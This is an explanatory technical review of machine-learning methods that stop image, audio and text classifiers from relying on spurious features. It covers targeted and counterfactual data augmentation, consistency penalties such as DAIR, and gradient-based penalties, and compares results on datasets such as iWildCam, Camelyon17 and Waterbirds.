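Simulations with the same numbers of features agreed with the theory when there were 100,000 training examples. With only 5,000, generic augmentation did reduce the error, because it stopped the model from memorizing individual examples by their noise. Domain-invariant augmentation also reduced the error, but only when there were few environments.

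### Three targeted augmentations

The theory assumes that someone can change the spurious features separately. Gao and colleagues did this for three datasets, using different expert knowledge for each.

**Animals in camera-trap photographs.** The iWildCam dataset has 129,809 training images from 243 cameras, and the task is to recognize 182 classes, including "empty". The augmentation works as follows:

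1. Cut out the animal with a segmentation mask. The dataset's creators had produced the masks automatically, by detecting each animal and then tracing its outline.
2. List the training cameras that have photographed the same species.
3. Pick a random empty image from one of those cameras and paste the animal onto it.

Step 2 makes the augmentation targeted. A camera that has recorded a species is probably in a suitable habitat for it, so the developer doesn't need a map. Gao and colleagues tested this assumption by using approximate coordinates to paste animals only within the same country, and the results were almost identical.

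**Tumours in tissue slides.** In Camelyon17, the task is to predict whether a small patch of a microscope slide contains tumour tissue. Pathologists stain the tissue to make cells visible, and the resulting colours differ between the three hospitals that supplied the training patches. Within the training data, a model could partly separate tumour from healthy tissue by average colour alone. The hospitals' patients also differ. Nearly half of the patients in one hospital have a later stage of breast cancer, while most in the other two have an earlier stage, and the stage affects how the cells look. An augmentation should therefore change the colour but keep the shapes of the cells.

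*Stain colour jitter*, a method that Tellez and colleagues had developed for pathology, does this in three steps. It converts the pixel values $x$ into the amount of each stain, using a known matrix $M$ of stain colours (unrelated to the $M$ above):

$$S = -\log(x + \epsilon)\,M^{-1}$$

It then replaces $S$ with $\alpha S + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is a random number close to 1 and $\beta$ is a random number close to 0, and converts the result back into pixel values. The new image looks as if another laboratory had stained the slide slightly more or less strongly.

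Gao and colleagues assembled a third dataset, BirdCalls, from recordings made in Hawaii, the southwestern Amazon and the northeastern United States. Its 4,897 five-second clips come from 12 microphones, 9 of which supply the training data. The model must classify each clip as one of 31 species or as having no bird call. The level of hiss and the microphone's gain are spurious, but background sounds such as Amazonian insects help identify the species because they indicate the region, and the regions share hardly any bird species.

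The augmentation first turns each clip into a spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time. It cuts out the bird call, using boxes experts drew, and pastes it onto a birdless recording from the same region. It then varies the spectrogram's colours to imitate different gain settings.

### Results on the three datasets

Tests on new cameras, hospitals and microphones gave these results:

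| Dataset and metric | No augmentation | Best other method tested | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.2 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 65.2% | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| BirdCalls, macro F1 | 27.8 | 31.8 | 37.8 |

*Macro F1* combines precision and recall into a score for each class, then averages those scores with equal weight, so rare species count as much as common ones. Here it runs from 0 to 100. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes Camelyon17, defines that dataset's metric as average accuracy across patches.

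The best other method on each dataset was a generic augmentation. On iWildCam and Camelyon17 it was RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard image changes, and on BirdCalls it was random filtering of high or low frequencies. Most methods that used environment labels to make the model invariant did about as well as no augmentation, or worse. The main exception was LISA, which blends examples of the same class from different environments and reached 73.6% on Camelyon17.

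Gao and colleagues tested whether keeping the habitat mattered by pasting animals onto backgrounds from every camera, and bird calls onto recordings from every region. Macro F1 fell from 36.5 to 34.7 on iWildCam and from 37.8 to 33.7 on BirdCalls. These drops support the theory, but the indiscriminate versions still beat no augmentation by 4.5 and 5.9 points, so most of the gain came from randomizing the background, even without preserving habitat. In the linear model with unlimited data, by contrast, removing the robust features loses all the benefit they could provide.

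The difference has two likely reasons. These datasets are small compared with the number of features, as in the simulation where domain-invariant augmentation helped. The augmentation was also applied to each image with a tuned probability (50% to 90% on iWildCam), so the model still trained on some animals in their own habitats.

Targeted augmentation helps less when the starting model is stronger. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a large version of the vision-language model CLIP on two of the datasets. Without targeted augmentation, it reached 96.0% on Camelyon17 and 43.5 on iWildCam. Targeted augmentation raised these to 97.1% and 45.5. On iWildCam, switching to CLIP helped about twice as much as adding targeted augmentation to the original model.

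### Learning the change from data

Hand-designed augmentations require someone to know what differs between environments and how to imitate it. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, had earlier tried to learn the change instead. They assume that every environment shows the same underlying images through its own transformation $G(x, e)$, and that the environment $e$ has no effect on the label. A suitable classifier then satisfies

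$$f(x) = f(G(x, e))$$

for every environment. This is the invariance condition from the start, with a learned $G$ in place of a change that someone has written down.

One method trains an image-to-image translation network on the training environments. The network splits an image into its content and a code for its environment. Replacing the code with a random one produces the same content in a different style, such as the same cells with a different stain. The method then trains a classifier on the original images and penalizes it for changing its prediction when the style changes.

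On Camelyon17, this method reached 94.8%, compared with 73.3% for ERM in the same experiments. Two years later, Gao and colleagues presented a lower figure, 90.5%, as a new state of the art. Their 75.3% was therefore the best result among the methods they ran themselves, not the best published. On FMoW, a set of aerial photographs labelled by land use, the method beat ERM by only one point (52.3% against 51.3%).

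Robey and colleagues attribute the success on Camelyon17 to the network's ability to vary colour and brightness, which account for most of the difference between the hospitals' slides. Aerial photographs from different places and years also differ in what people have built, which a change of style may not reproduce.

The network can imitate only the kinds of variation found in the training environments, so a new hospital with an unusual stain may still cause errors. It also cannot distinguish spurious differences from useful ones, so a network trained on camera-trap images might learn to turn savanna into forest. Gao and colleagues therefore classify such methods as altering every environment-dependent feature.

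### Using unlabelled images from the new environment

Some later methods use unlabeled images from the environment where the model will run. This makes the task easier, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of earlier methods.

In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) pretrained a network on unlabelled images to recognize when two altered views come from the same picture, then fine-tuned it on the labelled data. Pretraining raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 65.2% to 91.4%, about as much as stain colour jitter had, but raised macro F1 on iWildCam only from 30.4 to 31.2. Generic alterations such as cropping apparently connect slides from different hospitals much better than photographs from different habitats.

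Adding the targeted augmentations during fine-tuning improved results further on both datasets. Qu and Xie use a small constructed example to explain why pretraining and targeted augmentation can succeed together where each fails alone. Some inputs in the new environment cannot be produced by altering any labelled example, so targeted augmentation alone leaves errors. Pretraining links those inputs to others of the same class, so the model can extend the label to them.

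Qu and Xie also describe an augmentation that makes the training data more like the deployment data instead of randomizing a feature. Astronomers can confidently label only bright, nearby objects, but a telescope mostly records faint, distant ones. Qu and Xie altered the labelled measurements to look as they would if the objects were farther away, choosing distances that matched the unlabelled data. Together with pretraining, this raised classification accuracy by 3% over the previous best.

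Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *D-GAP* to avoid the need for a separate augmentation for each dataset. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases preserve most of the shapes, while the amplitudes carry much of the style. D-GAP mixes the amplitudes of a labelled image with those of an unlabelled image from the new environment, and keeps the labelled image's phases. It mixes more strongly at the frequencies where a small change would most affect the model's loss. Mixing amplitudes can leave blur and artefacts, so D-GAP also blends in some of the pixels directly.

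| Method | Unlabelled images from the new environment | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, learned transformation | No | – | 94.8% | – |
| Gao and colleagues, targeted augmentation | No | 36.5 | 90.5% | 37.8 |
| The same, with CLIP | No | 45.5 | 97.1% | – |
| Qu and Xie, pretraining alone | Yes | 31.2 | 91.4% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, D-GAP | Yes | 36.8 | 96.4% | 40.7 |

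On iWildCam, D-GAP is only 0.3 points above the hand-designed augmentation from 2023, despite the additional images. Its advantage is larger on the other two datasets, and it did not require knowledge of stains or habitats.

The evidence that D-GAP finds spurious frequencies is weak. A frequency that strongly affects the loss could just as well carry useful information. Wang and colleagues checked whether the most sensitive frequencies depend more on the environment than on the class. On Galaxy10, a set of galaxy images, the top 10% of frequencies overlapped by 0.555 for images of different classes from the same environment, and by 0.545 for images of the same class from different environments. The difference is in the expected direction but very small. The evidence that the method improves performance is stronger. Replacing the sensitivity map with fixed patterns of frequencies lowered performance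 on all four of their real-world datasets. On BirdCalls, for example, it fell from 40.7 to at most 38.4.

### Generating new backgrounds and removing objects

Developers can also edit images directly. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) compares two kinds of edit on ImageNet-9, a dataset with nine broad classes of object. One keeps the object and changes the background, so the label stays the same. The other removes the object, fills the hole, and trains the model *not* to predict the original class, so the loss penalizes a model that still predicts "bird" when only the forest remains.

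They tested the models on ordinary photographs and on composites whose background came from another class:

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Background from a random other class |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 82.0% | 51.5% |
| Background pixels shuffled | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| Object removed, hole filled by a generative model | 80.5% | 53.3% |
| Both | 81.2% | 58.2% |

The shuffled backgrounds helped more than the realistic fillings, even though they looked nothing like real places. A background apparently does not have to be plausible to help a model learn what to ignore. Chang and colleagues suggest that keeping the object also helped by giving the model more examples of objects, which would explain the small gain on ordinary photographs. The best of these models was still wrong on more than 40% of the composites.

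Newer image editors can change features that have no clear outline. For example, *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) used written instructions to make gender-swapped versions of portraits, which would be very hard to produce by cutting and pasting.

### Counterfactual edits to text

A spurious feature often can't be removed from a text, because it consists of the same words that carry the meaning. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton proposed a method that doesn't require identifying it. They asked people to change a text just enough to reverse its label, and trained models on both versions. Researchers call the combined data *counterfactually augmented data*.

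Unlike the usual augmentation, this method has an editor change the useful features, so the features left unchanged occur equally often with both labels. Suppose most positive film reviews in a dataset mention a famous director. If an editor adds a negative version of each that keeps the director's name, the name no longer predicts the label.

Counterfactual augmentation depends on editors changing all the useful features. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, illustrate this with an example from natural language inference, the sentence-comparison task in MultiNLI. The first sentence describes two children eating a pizza, and the second correctly states that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the second sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" stays the same, so it occurs with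 both labels and looks irrelevant. A model trained on many such pairs may then fail to change its prediction when "two" becomes "three".

Joshi and He formalized this in a linear model with robust features, spurious features and a label of $+1$ or $-1$. If the edits move all the robust features to the values typical of the opposite label, training recovers the model that ignores the spurious features. If the edits change only some of the robust features, the model also ignores the unedited ones, and it can do worse than with no augmentation. Suppose the robust and spurious features are equally informative in training, and the edits cover a third of the robust signal. The mean squared difference from the ideal model's output is then 1/4, compared with 1/6 for a model trained on the original data.

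They then tested this on edited examples from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. They sorted the edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type. A comparison model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The columns show accuracy on each type of edit:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed |
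|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word replacements or insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit by about four points and lowered it on every other type shown. Phrase replacements transferred better, probably because they are a broad category that includes many single-word changes.

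The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where training with word replacements raised accuracy on examples with changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%, even though the replacements did not target numbers. Edits can therefore help with features they don't cover, but developers can't rely on this.

Other results cast doubt on using such edits as ordinary training data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edits improved performance on data from other sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples. The edits sometimes made models less robust on deliberately difficult examples.

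Editors can even introduce spurious features themselves. Inserting "not" is an easy way to turn a true statement into a false one, and Joshi and He found that the edited SNLI data strengthened the existing link between negation and contradiction. When the training set size was fixed, including more types of edit raised accuracy on MultiNLI, which was not in the training data. This suggests that developers should ask editors for varied as well as minimal changes.

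### How augmentations fail

Wang and Veitch's guarantee for altered inputs holds when the alterations cover every value of the spurious feature and change nothing else. In most failures, the alterations violate one of these conditions.

An augmentation can make an image's label wrong or remove useful information. Blending two images can do this. For example, mixing a healthy tissue patch with an unlabelled one may add tumour cells to an image still labelled "healthy". When Wang and colleagues used only the pixel-blending part of D-GAP on Camelyon17, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 69.8% at the new hospital and from 92.3% to 87.5% at the training hospitals. A drop in the training environments is a warning sign, because removing only a spurious feature should not usually lower accuracy that much there.

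Performance in the training environments does not always drop when an augmentation removes a robust feature. When Gao and colleagues pasted bird calls onto recordings from every region, macro F1 on the training microphones was 76.0, about the same as the 75.6 for the targeted version. On new microphones, however, it was four points lower than for the targeted version. Developers therefore need test data from environments that they did not use in training to check whether they have removed a robust feature.

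An augmentation can leave artefacts, and a model can learn to use these signs of editing as a new spurious feature. When Chang and colleagues removed objects from photographs, they cut out rectangles because a hole in the exact shape of a bird would still reveal the bird.

Another of their methods appears to have failed in this way. They filled the rectangles with repeated tiles of background and trained the model to reject the original class. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed (81.9% against 82.0%). On composites of an object and a background from the same class, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 58.8%. Those backgrounds should have helped, so the model had probably learned to treat visible editing as a sign that the object was missing. A developer can check for this by pasting objects back onto their own backgrounds, because any change in the output would be a response to the editing.

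Artefacts can also make an augmentation look better than it is if the test images contain the same ones. Chang and colleagues left out the augmentation that swapped in backgrounds from other classes because the test composites in ImageNet-9 were made in the same way, which would have made the comparison unfair.

**The augmentation covers too little of the feature.** The model may then give the same answer to both versions of every training pair and still fail in a new environment. The edits to SNLI are one example. Another is varying the colours of bird-call spectrograms, which imitates different gain settings but leaves the background noise unchanged. Used without pasting the calls onto new recordings, this scored 26.1 on BirdCalls, slightly below training with no augmentation.

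Testing each type of change separately can show which ones the model still responds to, but only for changes the developer has thought of. Labelled data from a new environment can show how much the augmentations miss overall. Gao and colleagues trained a model on 365 clips from the new microphones in BirdCalls, and it scored a macro F1 of 51.9 on other clips from those microphones. A model trained with the targeted augmentation had scored 37.8 on all the clips from those microphones. The two test sets differ in size, but the gap suggests that new background noise and gain settings were only part of what made those microphones difficult.

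## Choosing how to enforce the invariance

A developer with altered copies of the training examples can add them to the training data. Both versions of a duck image then have the label "waterbird", but the loss doesn't compare the model's outputs on the two. Some methods add this comparison to the loss. Others penalize the model for responding to the spurious feature and don't need altered copies.

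### One invariance pair in numbers

An *invariance pair* is two inputs that differ only in a feature the model should ignore. Write $x$ for the original and $\tilde x$ for the altered copy. Plain augmentation minimizes the average of their losses:

$$L_{\text{aug}} = \tfrac12\,\ell(f(x), y) + \tfrac12\,\ell(f(\tilde x), y)$$

A *consistency penalty* adds a term for the disagreement between the outputs, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

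$$L = L_{\text{aug}} + \lambda\,\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p) + \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, p)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the probabilities the model assigns to each class for the two inputs. The KL divergence is zero only when $p$ and $\tilde p$ are identical.

Suppose a model gives a duck a 0.9 probability of being a waterbird on a lake and 0.6 in a forest. The two losses are $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ and $-\ln 0.6 = 0.511$, which average 0.308, and the disagreement is 0.269. The table compares this model with two that ignore the background:

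| Probability on lake, in forest | Augmentation loss | Disagreement | Total, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Total, $\lambda = 1$ | Total, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.308 | 0.269 | 0.335 | 0.577 | 2.996 |
| 0.7, 0.7 | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

With augmentation alone, the model that uses the background has the lowest total. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.18, the consistent 0.7 model has the lowest total. Above 1.43, even a model that always answers 50% beats the one that uses the background. A heavy penalty can therefore push training towards a useless constant output if training doesn't find an informative invariant model first.

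Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, compared this penalty, with $\lambda = 1$, to plain augmentation on the same number of copies per image. The penalty raised accuracy from 75.0% to 75.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 79.3% to 80.1% on ImageNet. The copies were ordinary crops and flips, and the test data had no shift in a spurious feature, so these gains show only that the penalty can slightly improve general accuracy.

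They also tried making the prediction invariant by construction, by averaging the model's scores over all copies before computing the loss. On CIFAR-100 this reached only 64.3% when they tested the model on single images. The average can be right even when the individual outputs disagree, so training does little to correct each output. Adding the penalty raised this version to 75.9% too.

### When augmentation leaves the shortcut in place

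Plain augmentation can fail badly when the copies only weaken the spurious correlation. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (Huang, Halbe and colleagues, 2021) analyses a linear example. The target is $y = u + \varepsilon$, where the useful feature $u$ has variance 1 and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.25. The model receives $u$ and a spurious feature $s$. In the original data $s = y$, so $s$ predicts the target perfectly. In the copies $s = 0.5y$ plus noise with variance 0.1, and in the test data $s = 0$.

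Their method, *data augmented loss invariant regularization* (DAIR), penalizes a difference between the two losses instead of the two outputs:

$$L_{\text{DAIR}} = L_{\text{aug}} + \lambda\Big(\sqrt{\ell(f(x), y)} - \sqrt{\ell(f(\tilde x), \tilde y)}\Big)^2$$

The copy has its own label $\tilde y$, which equals $y$ when the alteration leaves the label unchanged. For the duck above, the penalty is $(\sqrt{0.511} - \sqrt{0.105})^2 = 0.152$. With unlimited data, the solutions to the linear example are:

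| Training | Weight on the useful feature | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0 | 1.25 |
| Originals and copies | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Copies only | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Originals and copies, DAIR with very large $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.25 |

More data would not help plain augmentation here, because $s$ still carries information about $y$ in every copy. DAIR succeeds because $s$ changes within each pair, and the two losses can match on every pair only if the model ignores $s$.

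The result depends on the copies being imperfect. If the copies replaced $s$ with pure noise, training on them alone would also reach the ideal weight of 1, without a penalty. Keeping the originals would still leave the weight at 0.85, because $s$ equals $y$ in half of the training data. A developer with a thorough augmentation can therefore try dropping the originals before adding a penalty.

Colored MNIST shows the same failure in a neural network. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so expected accuracy cannot exceed 75%. Each digit is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in most training images but in only 10% of test images. Huang and colleagues gave the copies random colours. Accuracy was 32.7% without augmentation, 29.6% with plain augmentation and 73.1% with DAIR.

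Random colours didn't help at all, probably because the copies could have any colour, while the originals and the test images were always red or green. A network can fit both the originals and the copies by using colour on red and green digits and shape on the rest. DAIR penalizes this strategy because the strategy gives an original and its copy different losses.

Huang and colleagues also ran both kinds of penalty on ImageNet-9, using copies in which the object appears on a random background:

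| Training | Ordinary photographs | Random backgrounds | Backgrounds from the next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 69.4% | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Plain augmentation | 64.0% | 58.1% | 48.2% |
| KL penalty on outputs | 70.8% | 65.4% | 64.1% |
| DAIR | 72.9% | 63.5% | 62.0% |

Plain augmentation lost five points on ordinary photographs, and both penalties more than recovered them. The gains on the composites are weaker evidence because the training copies were composites too.

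A penalty adds nothing when augmentation alone already makes the model invariant. Huang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on digits rotated to every angle. The KL penalty and DAIR beat plain augmentation when the augmented copies covered only rotations of up to 30 degrees, but no penalty improved on it when the copies covered the full circle.

### Matching outputs or matching losses

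The KL penalty is wrong when the correct answer should change with the input. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that counts zebras in a photograph. If an editor removes one of two zebras, the answer should change from 2 to 1, but a penalty on different outputs would discourage that change. DAIR only requires the model to be equally accurate on both versions.

One test used a system that tracks what a user has asked for in a conversation, such as a restaurant or a train. The system had memorized British place names and did worse with American ones. The augmentation scrambled the names in the training conversations and changed the labels to match. On conversations with new names, the system got every detail of a turn right 48.4% of the time without augmentation, 53.1% with plain augmentation, 56.1% with DAIR and 40.5% with the KL penalty.

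Matching losses is also a weaker constraint, which can be a drawback when the output should stay the same. Two outputs can give the right class the same probability but divide the rest differently among the wrong classes. DAIR doesn't penalize this, but the KL penalty does. The two methods did about equally well on ImageNet-9, so the difference may seldom matter for accuracy.

### Using natural groups instead of copies

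Sometimes a dataset already contains several pictures of the same thing. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, penalize variation in the model's output within such groups. Let $S_1, \dots, S_m$ be sets of examples that share both a label and an identity, such as photographs of one person wearing glasses. The penalty is

$$\hat C = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\big(f(x_i) - \hat\mu_j\big)^2$$

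where $\hat\mu_j$ is the average output in group $j$. For classifiers they apply it to the *logits*, the scores before the model converts them into probabilities. The duck's logits are $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ and $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, so the penalty is 0.80. An example with no partner adds nothing.

In one experiment, a network was trained to detect glasses in 20,000 CelebA photographs. Every picture that showed glasses had first been compressed to lower its quality. About 5,000 of the pictures belonged to groups showing the same person with glasses.

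| Test pictures | Error without the penalty | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quality with glasses, as in training | 2% | 13% |
| Lower quality without glasses | 65% | 28% |

The penalty raises the error considerably if conditions don't change between training and deployment. On these figures, it lowers the average error only if more than about 23% of the pictures in deployment come from the reversed condition. Part of the increase in error may come from the pairs, since two photographs of a person also differ in pose, lighting and background.

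Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen then replaced the natural groups with 5,000 pictures of people in glasses, each paired with a copy at a slightly different compression level. Training on these copies without the penalty did not noticeably help, because every copy was still a low-quality picture of someone in glasses, so quality predicted the label as well as before. Adding the penalty worked better than it had with the natural groups, because only the quality varied within each pair. A penalty can therefore work with only a small variation in the spurious feature, even when that variation leaves the correlation in the training data unchanged.

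### Setting the weight of the penalty

Validation accuracy is a poor guide to choosing $\lambda$ if the validation data contain the same spurious correlation. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using the largest weight that doesn't raise the validation loss much. They also prove that, for small shifts and a version of the penalty based on the standard deviation of the loss, $\lambda$ should equal the expected shift, measured in standard deviations of the spurious feature within a group. Few developers will know that number, but the rule explains why a larger expected shift calls for a larger penalty.

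For DAIR, Huang and colleagues prove that the average penalty at the optimum is at most $\ln K / \lambda$ in a balanced task with $K$ classes. With two classes and $\lambda = 100$, this is 0.007, far below the duck's 0.152. Raising $\lambda$ further adds little invariance and slows training. In one experiment with rotated digits, a weight of 16 gave 82.7% accuracy after 40 passes through the data and 89.2% after 160. A weight of 100 gave 47.0% and 69.4%, so a penalty that seems to hurt accuracy may just need more training.

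The useful range of penalty weights also depends on the task. DAIR needed a weight of 100 or 1,000 on Colored MNIST, while the KL penalty worked well with a weight of 1 on ImageNet. In answering questions about photographs, a strong DAIR penalty kept 98% of correct answers correct after an irrelevant edit, but accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points.

### Correcting the gradient

*Invariance Pair Guidance*, the method of Surner and colleagues, needs only a small set of pairs, and doesn't add the penalty to the ordinary loss. Each training step makes two separate updates:

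1. The first update uses only the invariance pairs. It moves the weights along a *corrective gradient* $g_C$, which makes the model's internal evidence for each class more alike within a pair. A second term keeps examples with different labels apart, so that the model can't satisfy the first by treating every input the same.
2. The second update uses the ordinary training loss $\ell$, but limits the length of its gradient. Let $\delta$ be the share of pairs in which the model predicts two different classes, and $\tau$ a chosen threshold. The gradient becomes

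$$g_T = \begin{cases} \alpha\,\lVert g_C\rVert\,\dfrac{\nabla \ell}{\lVert\nabla \ell\rVert} & \text{if } \delta \ge \tau \\[2mm] \nabla \ell, \text{ shortened to at most } 2\lVert g_C\rVert & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the ordinary update is a tenth as long as the correction whenever too many pairs disagree, so the ordinary loss can't outweigh the correction, however strongly the data favour the spurious feature.

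Surner and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-100, where the background matches the bird in every training image. They added 124 pairs showing the same bird on both backgrounds, equal to 2.6% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 37.9% for ERM and 86.3% for their method. With only 40 pairs, their method still reached 83.9%.

They also tried applying the ordinary loss and the pair loss without rescaling the gradients, which reached only 33.1% on Waterbirds-100 and 10.2% on Colored MNIST, where the full method reached 72.8%. They conclude that adding the losses isn't enough. But DAIR also adds its penalty to the ordinary loss, and it reached 73.1% on Colored MNIST with a large weight and a copy of every training image. The version without rescaling probably gave the pairs too little weight, so the experiment is better evidence for balancing the two signals than for using separate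 updates.

The switch at $\tau$ doesn't explain the success either. The main results on Waterbirds-100 and Colored MNIST used $\tau = 0$, so the stricter rule applied at every step. On CelebA, where the gender-swapped portraits sometimes differed in other ways, the full method reached 74.7%, applying the stricter rule throughout gave 70.9%, and the version without rescaling gave 72.2%. Results varied by 5 to 9 points between runs, so these differences are not meaningful.

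The Waterbirds experiment shows that a few pairs can be enough when the background predicts the label perfectly. Because it doesn't include plain augmentation with the same 124 pairs, we can't tell how much of the gain required a corrective gradient.

### Penalizing sensitivity to part of the input

If a developer can mark a spurious feature but has no good way to alter it, they can penalize the model's sensitivity to the marked region. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the *input gradient*, which measures how much the output would change if each input value changed slightly. A mask $A$ has the value 1 wherever the model should ignore the input and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

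$$L = \sum_n \ell(f(x_n), y_n) + \lambda\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \ln p_{nk}\Big)^2$$

where $d$ runs over the input values, such as pixels, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability of class $k$ for example $n$.

The logarithm keeps the penalty effective when the model is confident. In a two-class logistic model that gives a spurious input the weight $w$, the slope of the probability itself is $p(1-p)w$. At $p = 0.999$ this is about $0.001w$, so penalizing it would barely affect a confident model, even one that relied heavily on the input. The slope of the summed logarithms is $(1-2p)w$, or about $-w$ at the same point. Ross and colleagues chose the logarithm because it worked best in practice.

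One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit exactly, but in testing it was random. A network trained without masks got 55% of the test images right. A network trained with masks over the squares got about 96%, the same as one trained and tested on digits without squares.

Ross and colleagues did not compare this with augmentation, which would have been easy here because a square that can be masked can also be given a random shade. The penalty is more useful where a realistic replacement is hard to make. It may also need few masks. In a simpler test with coloured pixels, 50 masked examples (0.2% of the data) were enough to change which rule the network learned, as long as every training batch included some of them.

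Masks can't isolate a feature that affects the same pixels as the useful features, such as image quality or a person's gender. Even for backgrounds, guidance by region has done worse than pairs. On Waterbirds-100, Surner and colleagues list 56.1% worst-group accuracy for the best of three methods that penalize a model for relying on anything outside a box around the bird. They took that figure from an earlier paper rather than rerunning the method under identical conditions.

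### Penalizing sensitivity to a concept

*RR-ClArC*, which *From Hope to Safety* (2023) introduced, applies the same idea inside the network. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at some layer and $\tilde f$ the part of the network that turns them into an output. The developer collects examples with and without the spurious feature and finds the direction $h$ in which their activations differ. The loss then penalizes the slope of the output in that direction:

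$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

This can cover features with no fixed location. *From Hope to Safety* compares it with the input-gradient penalty, which failed to make models focus on the object unless the spurious feature was confined to one region. The paper also tests a form of augmentation that adds the direction $h$ to the activations during training. This raised accuracy on most tasks but only slightly reduced sensitivity to the feature. RR-ClArC had the best trade-off between accuracy on clean data and accuracy on biased data.

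These tests measure sensitivity as the share of biased examples for which moving along $h$ would raise the output. RR-ClArC brought this share close to 0.5, meaning the feature no longer pushes the output consistently in one direction. The measure ignores the size of each effect, so large effects in opposite directions could also produce 0.5. It also uses the same slope that the penalty reduces, so accuracy on data without the correlation is better evidence.

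Finding the right direction is hard when the feature predicts the label perfectly. Examples with and without the feature then belong to different classes, so $h$ may point from one class to the other, and penalizing $h$ would also remove useful information. *From Hope to Safety* acknowledges a milder form of this problem, in which accuracy on clean data can fall because the network represents the spurious feature together with related useful ones. A developer who can insert the feature artificially avoids the problem, but then also has invariance pairs.

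### Do saliency maps show what a model uses?

Researchers often use heat maps of input gradients, one kind of *saliency map*, to show which parts of an image a model relies on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli question this practice in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). They analyse a small network whose inputs consist of several blocks. One block, in a random position, contains the signal, and the others contain only noise. They prove that the trained network classifies correctly but that its input gradient is as large in the noise blocks as in the signal block.

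The network has to respond to the signal wherever it appears, so its output is sensitive to every block. The gradient correctly measures what would change the output, but readers of a gradient map may think it shows what the current output is based on. Ross and colleagues had already conceded that input gradients capture salience less well than other methods, but argued that they are "exactly what is required for constraining the decision boundary".

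That answer holds for a large gradient. If a network would respond to a grey square in any corner, a developer wants to penalize this even on images where the corner is empty. The answer is less convincing for a small gradient, which only shows that the output doesn't respond to slight changes. A network's output could stay the same under small changes in the shade of a square but switch when the shade crosses a threshold. The gradient would then be zero almost everywhere, and the penalty would not detect the dependence.

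Successful training with a gradient penalty therefore doesn't establish invariance, and neither does a heat map that is blank over the background. The 96% accuracy with random squares is stronger evidence, because it was measured by changing the feature itself.

### Matching the method to the available knowledge

The methods differ most in what the developer has to supply:

| Method | What the developer needs | Training cost relative to ERM |
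|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, copies only | A way to alter every example thoroughly | About 1× |
| KL penalty or DAIR | Copies matched to their originals | About 2× |
| Conditional variance penalty | Some groups with the same label and identity | Little extra if the groups are already in the data |
| Invariance Pair Guidance | A few dozen to about a thousand clean pairs | 1.5× to 3× |
| Input-gradient penalty | Masks on some examples | About 2× |
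| RR-ClArC | Examples with and without the feature | Somewhat more than 1×, for the extra derivative |

DAIR takes about 2× the compute of training on one version of each example. DAIR and the KL penalty take almost no more compute than augmentation that already uses both versions, so a developer who has matched copies can easily try them. The figure for input gradients is an estimate by Surner and colleagues for a related method.

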